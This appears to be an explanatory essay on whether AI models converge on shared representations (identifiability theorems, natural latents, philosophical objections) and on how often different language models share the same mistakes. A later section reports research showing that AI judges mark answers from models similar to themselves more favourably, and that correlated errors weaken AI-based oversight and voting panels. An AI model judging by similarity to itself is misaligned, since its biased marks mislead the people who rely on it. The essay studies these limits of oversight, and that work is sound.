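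The problem disappears if some of the pairs link a cat with a dog, because the first network is then penalized. Balestriero and LeCun's formal conditions allow such pairs, although they describe good pairs as two observations of one scene. Li's objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows that pairs that fit this description literally guarantee nothing unless the representation is long enough to cover every difference between states. Li also stresses, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, that the theorem does not cover the experiments, because a caption does not identify everything in a picture. The experiments remain good evidence that paired descriptions help, but not that the representations converge up to a rotation.

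### When equal predictions mean equal representations

A different set of theorems starts from what models predict. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute their output in a particular way, as most language models do. In its last step, such a model has a list of M numbers, f(x), for the text so far, and another list, g(y), for every possible next token. The probability it gives to the token y is

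p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Suppose that a second model, with lists f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities. Take any two tokens, u and v, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

[g(u) − g(v)]·f(x) = [g*(u) − g*(v)]·f*(x).

Every pair of tokens provides one such equation. If M of the pairs differ in independent directions, there are enough equations to solve for all M numbers in f(x). The solution is

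f(x) = T f*(x),

where T is a fixed table of numbers, the same for every text. One model's representations are thus a linear transformation of the other's. This is an identifiability result, since the predictions fix the representation except for the choice of T.

The requirement that both models have M independent directions is called the diversity condition. Large vocabularies make it easy to meet. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens but representations of only around a thousand numbers. *All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Suppose a model has three tokens, with the lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first number is the same for all three, so it cancels when the model compares tokens. The first number of f(x) could therefore change in any way without affecting the model's predictions.

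If the condition holds, any property that can be computed as a weighted sum of one model's coordinates can also be computed that way from the other's. But a linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which items are nearest to each other. Suppose one model puts three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second item is the nearest to the first. Tripling the first coordinate moves the second item to (3, 0), and the third becomes the nearest. Two models could therefore make identical predictions and still have a low neighbour overlap.

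The theorem also covers only the last representation before the output, and it requires the models to assign the same probabilities to every text. Models trained on different records usually fail this requirement. Talkie and its modern twin, for example, make different predictions about many sentences.

### When predictions are only close

Even two training runs on the same data never produce exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, proved that nearly equal probabilities guarantee very little. Suppose two image models classify the same photograph:

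| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.9990 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using one when the other is correct. Here it is less than 0.002 nats, even though the first model treats the photograph as nine times more likely to show a dog than a car and the second does the opposite. The arrangement inside a model depends on these ratios, but they barely affect the loss because both answers are so unlikely.

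Nielsen and colleagues used this effect to build pairs of models whose KL divergence falls towards zero while their representations stay unrelated. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the linear similarity of the representations never rose above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Something similar happened in ordinary training. They trained an image classifier twice, having it represent each image with only two numbers. In one run the trucks fell between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a linear similarity of only 0.55. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the example shows that equally good models can differ inside, but not that models with nearly identical predictions do. In another experiment, on artificial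 data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had also found that models' representations approach a linear match as networks and datasets grow.

A stronger kind of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the logits are close enough on average, the representations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence also limits the distance between logits, provided that no probability falls below some minimum τ:

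(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 then allows a squared distance of more than 23,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones, the ones that copied the logits preserved more of the larger model's concepts than the ones that matched the probabilities.

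What a shared world guarantees also depends on how agreement is defined. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the criteria for agreement and examines which learning conditions make it reliable under each one. It also describes a study of artificial languages that share only the upper levels of a grammar. The study's theory predicted when models of different languages would share neighbours and when they would share coordinates, and the representations of trained transformers matched these predictions.

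### Rules that fit the same evidence

Huh and colleagues describe their hypothesis as related to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth about a world that exists independently of us. Its defenders argue that the success of science would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Critics reply that theories have often made successful predictions while relying on things that do not exist, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law shows that a model can also succeed for reasons other than being close to the truth.

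Evidence may also fail to determine which theory is right, a problem known as underdetermination. In an example the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in the 1950s, something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined from 2050 on, which would be green under one theory and blue under the other.

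Goodman argued that we can't prefer "green" just because it is simpler, since which word is simpler depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that have served well in past predictions.

The coin with the missing tails is a case of underdetermination that arises in practice. A record with 75% heads fits equally well with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and a complete record, a 60% coin whose record lacks half of the tails, or a fair coin whose record lacks two thirds of them. More entries cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as more observations cannot distinguish between some accounts of cause and effect, but information about how the record was made can.

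Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence even if many representations fit the data. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and networks tend to find simple solutions. Goodman's argument applies to the third reason, because what is simple for a network depends on its design and the form of its input. Networks of similar design might therefore all learn "green" because they share a bias. The bias may well be a good one, since these networks often predict new data successfully, but their agreement would still come partly from their design and partly from the evidence.

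### Different senses, different worlds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early 20th century that every species lives in a world of its own, made up of what it can sense and act on. In his best-known example, a tick waits on a branch until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off. It drops, uses warmth to tell whether it has landed on an animal, and feels its way to bare skin. Hardly anything else in the meadow matters to it. A bee in the same meadow responds to flowers that the tick never detects.

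Uexküll's point is a good objection to the idea that a shared world is enough to make systems agree. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis about AI models, which concerns systems that perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a specialised system may take shortcuts and never converge with others. For general models, Uexküll's point applies mainly to the data. Photographs, medical scans and satellite images all come from instruments that people designed to detect what interests them. Models trained on these images might agree because people chose what the images would record.

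### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason for optimism called the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a short summary of one part of the world is usually enough to predict distant parts, human concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and very different minds would learn the same ones. In a box of gas, for example, the positions of individual molecules soon stop being useful for predicting the gas at the other end, but the temperature remains useful.

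Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this idea precise with "natural latents". A latent is a hidden quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations. Suppose that the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once L is known, X₁ contains no further information about X₂;
- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone.

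The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are two long series of its flips. Either series is enough to estimate the bias accurately, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one series from the other.

Suppose a second learner gives the observations the same probabilities but explains them with a different latent, K, which satisfies mediation. Then K must contain all the information in L. Once K is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of L worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂. These two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so L is fixed once K is known. If K also satisfies redundancy, the same argument with K and L swapped shows that the two latents contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

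The theorem guarantees that such concepts can be translated between learners with different internal designs. But it requires the learners to already agree on the probabilities of the observations, and a filtered record can prevent that agreement. The redundancy condition excludes anything that only one part of the record reveals. The result also depends on how one divides the observations into parts, and a different division may have different natural latents or none.

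Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question how much of the world fits it. Even for a gas, the useful summary depends on what an observer can measure. Someone who cannot tell two gases apart needs only the temperature, pressure and volume of a mixture, while someone who can tell them apart must also track its composition. Defenders can answer that the second description extends the first instead of contradicting it. This seems reasonable for gases, but nobody has shown that it holds for concepts such as "fairness" or "deception".

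### Relations in the data or things in the world

Even if models came to share a representation, it could still be unclear what it represented. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog or of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case it occurs in error for the horse, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no error. Measuring how often the state occurs with each kind of picture cannot show which it represents. Finding a matching state in a second network cannot show this either, because that state is ambiguous in the same way.

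Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and how that use contributes to success or failure in a task. They distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, and the stronger one is that they recover the structure of reality. In their view, similarity between representations supports at most the modest reading.

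Another 2026 paper, *Reality and Practice*, accepts the evidence of convergence but rejects the reference to Plato. It argues that the mathematics deals only with relations, namely which things a model treats as similar and how often observations occur together, and does not require an ideal object behind the data. The paper draws instead on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that members of a category may resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature. On this reading, text and images match because people use words and pictures together, under physical constraints, and the common pattern will shift as those practices change.

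The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" in their derivation could be just a label for observations, and that the "platonic reality" could be the pattern of co-occurrence itself. But the two readings lead to different expectations about models trained on records from other periods or cultures. If convergence reflects human practice, such models should differ wherever the practices did, even with unlimited data. If it reflects the physical world, the differences should shrink as the records become more complete.

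### The guarantees and their conditions

| Condition | What then follows | Does actual training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners see the same endless record, and neither rules out what the other considers possible | Their predictions about the rest of the record merge | Only loosely. Developers use different collections, and networks are not exact Bayesian learners |
| Two records of the same objects share some features | With unlimited data, the learners agree about how common the shared features are | Partly. Text and images share some features, but each also omits things the other contains |
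| Contrastive learners get unlimited data in which every event has exactly one record and every record one event | Their tables of similarities match, apart from a constant | No. Captions omit details, and one scene can have many captions |
| JEPAs get lossless records and matching pairs, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation | They learn the same representation up to a rotation | No. Captions are not lossless, and pairs that always show the same state usually leave many best solutions |
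| Two models of the same form give exactly equal probabilities, and their outputs are diverse enough | Their last representations match up to a linear transformation | The outputs are usually diverse enough, but the probabilities are never exactly equal |
| Two such models have nearly equal logits | Their last representations nearly match up to a linear transformation | Possibly, when one model learns to copy another's logits. Ordinary training does not ensure it |
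| Two learners agree about the probabilities of the observations, and each explains them with a natural latent | Their latents contain the same information | Unknown for most concepts. It is most plausible for quantities that many separate observations reveal, such as temperature |

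## When models agree on wrong answers

People can check a chatbot's answer by asking a chatbot from another company the same question. If the two agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar data may share mistakes as well as knowledge.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they also choose among the three wrong options at random, they pick the same one a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer for 1.3% of the questions. An answer they agree on is then right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013), or about 98%.

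Now suppose that each model is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong on 15% of the questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Only one right | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 9% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 89% |

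The models with shared errors agree more often, on 84% of questions instead of 65%, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. This is mostly because they fail on the same questions. If both were wrong on only 4% of questions and picked the same wrong option on 60% of those, an agreed answer would still be right 96% of the time.

Shared errors also make voting less useful. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

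In practice, a majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote often missed it because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

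### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 on another, Stanford's Helm. Average error agreement was 0.42 on the first and 0.60 on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 0.13 and 0.33. (The first figure is lower because most questions on that leaderboard have ten options.)

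The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, though on Helm by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Such agreement could have serious consequences in hiring. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

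A forecasting study seems to show even stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also calculated the average correlation without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. It was 0.78, about the same as before. This check would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had learned.

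Spiro's definition of error inflates these correlations. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half of the events happen and two people independently say 30% or 70% at random, their errors still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures use the same definition. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

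### Correcting for chance and for tempting options

Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are often right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a similarity measure that allows for this, called CAPA. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c. If every question has m options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, the agreement between two independent models would be

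e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

and CAPA is (c − e) / (1 − e). In the example of the two models that are right 80% of the time, e is 0.653. Independent errors give a CAPA of 0, while the shared errors give (0.84 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.54.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate groups had higher CAPA. This matters when developers use one model to mark another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version). Across all nine judges tested, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

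CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But if one wrong option accounts for 80% of wrong answers and the other two for 10% each, independent models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time, which is more than the average on Helm.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimated from other models how tempting the wrong options were. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they calculated

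A = (cases where both give the same wrong answer) / (cases where at least one is wrong).

The expected value for independent models is

E = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide. The corrected score is (A − E) / (1 − E). Average scores remained above zero. They were about 0.17 for the fifth of pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the fifth whose writing was least alike, as judged by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's.

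The correction has two limits. First, some of the agreement that remains after it could come from questions that are hard for everyone. In the example with shared errors, A is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If h is 0.6, so that temptation fully explains which wrong option the models choose, the corrected score is still 0.31, because the models fail on the same questions. Second, the correction partly discounts mistakes that all 38 models share, since those mistakes raise h and therefore E. These are the worst mistakes for someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, because consulting more models will not expose them.

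### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts error correlation into a number of independent votes. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two responses.

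| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges (five small open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

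More independent votes do not guarantee a more accurate result. Adding the small models to the leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, but the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Why models share mistakes

Shared difficulty seems to explain little of why models agree on wrong answers. Kohli sorted questions by how much human annotators disagreed about them and simulated independent votes within each group. This accounted for 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult small models found each question, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. But these adjustments would miss questions that are easy for people and small models yet mislead the leading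 models.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes mistaken. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models unanimously contradicted the official answer on 8.9% of the questions in a test about images, roughly the rate of marking errors that a separate human check had found. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the questions flagged from models' response patterns were mismarked or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Unanimity doesn't prove that the key is wrong, though. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three disputed questions, which found independent support for a marking error in only one.

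A few marking errors can make accurate models' mistakes look highly correlated. Suppose 4% of the official answers in a two-option test are wrong, and two strong judges each truly err on 4% of questions, independently of each other. Both judges will appear wrong on nearly all the mismarked questions, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.46. The errors of a weak judge that is right two thirds of the time would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with those of a strong judge. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern, with average correlations of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between leading and small models.

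That does not show that marking errors caused the pattern. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they did this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. On a second dataset, on response safety, GPT, Claude and Grok were only 71% accurate and had a correlation of 0.60. A few wrong labels could not explain these results, although the models may have shared a standard of safety that differed from the human raters'.

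The format of a test can also create shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model.

Training on human ratings is another possible cause, since different companies' raters may like the same kinds of answer. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested the idea by training three small models further on preferences, and the correlation between their errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. In this test, preference training alone did not produce the high correlations seen in leading models, but companies do far more of it.

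Nobody has isolated the effect of training one model on another's outputs. Such training can transfer habits. For example, training with Claude's help left an early version of the model talkie writing in the lists typical of websites. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. Some common origin seems likely, but the models' answers alone aren't enough to identify it.

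The evidence that shared web text causes shared errors in large language models is also mostly correlational. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, which the paper attributes to shared training material. Spiro found that people's forecasting biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases across five topics. This would be expected if the models had learned the biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to establish that they did.

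The most direct test, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), used much smaller systems. Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict facts about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance, using either the same sample of people or separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but classifiers trained on the same sample usually failed on the same people more often. This difference faded as the samples grew.

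The fading makes sense, because two large random samples from one source contain nearly the same patterns. Companies that collect web text separately may be drawing such samples. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts are rare in five different text collections, which is consistent with this. If many writers share a misconception, it will appear as a consistent error in every such collection, and models can learn it even if their training sets have no documents in common.

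### A more independent witness

Asking the same model again adds the least information. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. When at least 80% of the model's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Using different models can improve accuracy even though they share some errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that different models agreed on solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for choosing one model's most frequent answer. The paper attributes the gain to the lower correlation between different models' errors. The answer format probably helped too, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and two unrelated mistakes rarely give the same number.

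Training a second model on different data can make its errors more independent of the first's. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared image classifiers that were all 74% to 78% accurate. Errors were most alike when models differed only in their random starting values, less alike when the architecture differed, less again when the training objective differed, and least alike when the dataset differed. Combining a standard classifier (76.5% accurate) with a model trained on web images and their captions (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%. The models trained on different data often had different objectives as well, so the data may not explain the whole effect.

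No comparable experiment exists for large language models. Talkie and its modern twin would suit one because they share a design but almost no training text. A researcher could measure their error agreement on questions whose answers have not changed since 1930, and compare it with that of two models trained on separate samples of the modern web. Talkie's lower accuracy would complicate the comparison.

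Another option is to give the model new evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model answers agreed. On three sets of questions, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then asked again, supplying retrieved documents with arguments against the agreed answer. The majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3% to 6% of those where it had been right. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

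Retrieving counter-evidence is more useful as a warning than as a correction. Suppose that 15% of unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 wrong ones and 34 right ones change. About 47% of the changed answers were originally wrong, which is a good reason to have a doctor review them, but 120 wrong answers remain unchanged. Retrieval also depends on what people have written, and documents that repeat the models' mistake will reinforce it.

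A measurement depends on the fact itself, so its errors usually have different causes from those of a model trained on text. In the forecasting study, for example, comparing the three models' forecasts with what happened revealed that they all expected "yes" too often. Comparing the models only with one another could not have revealed this, because they leaned the same way.

Testing models on questions with known answers can also show how far to trust their agreement on unchecked questions. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model this way. If two models are both wrong on 15% of questions, a random sample of 400 questions with reliable answers would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample, and reliable answers are hardest to get for the questions where people most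 want a second opinion.
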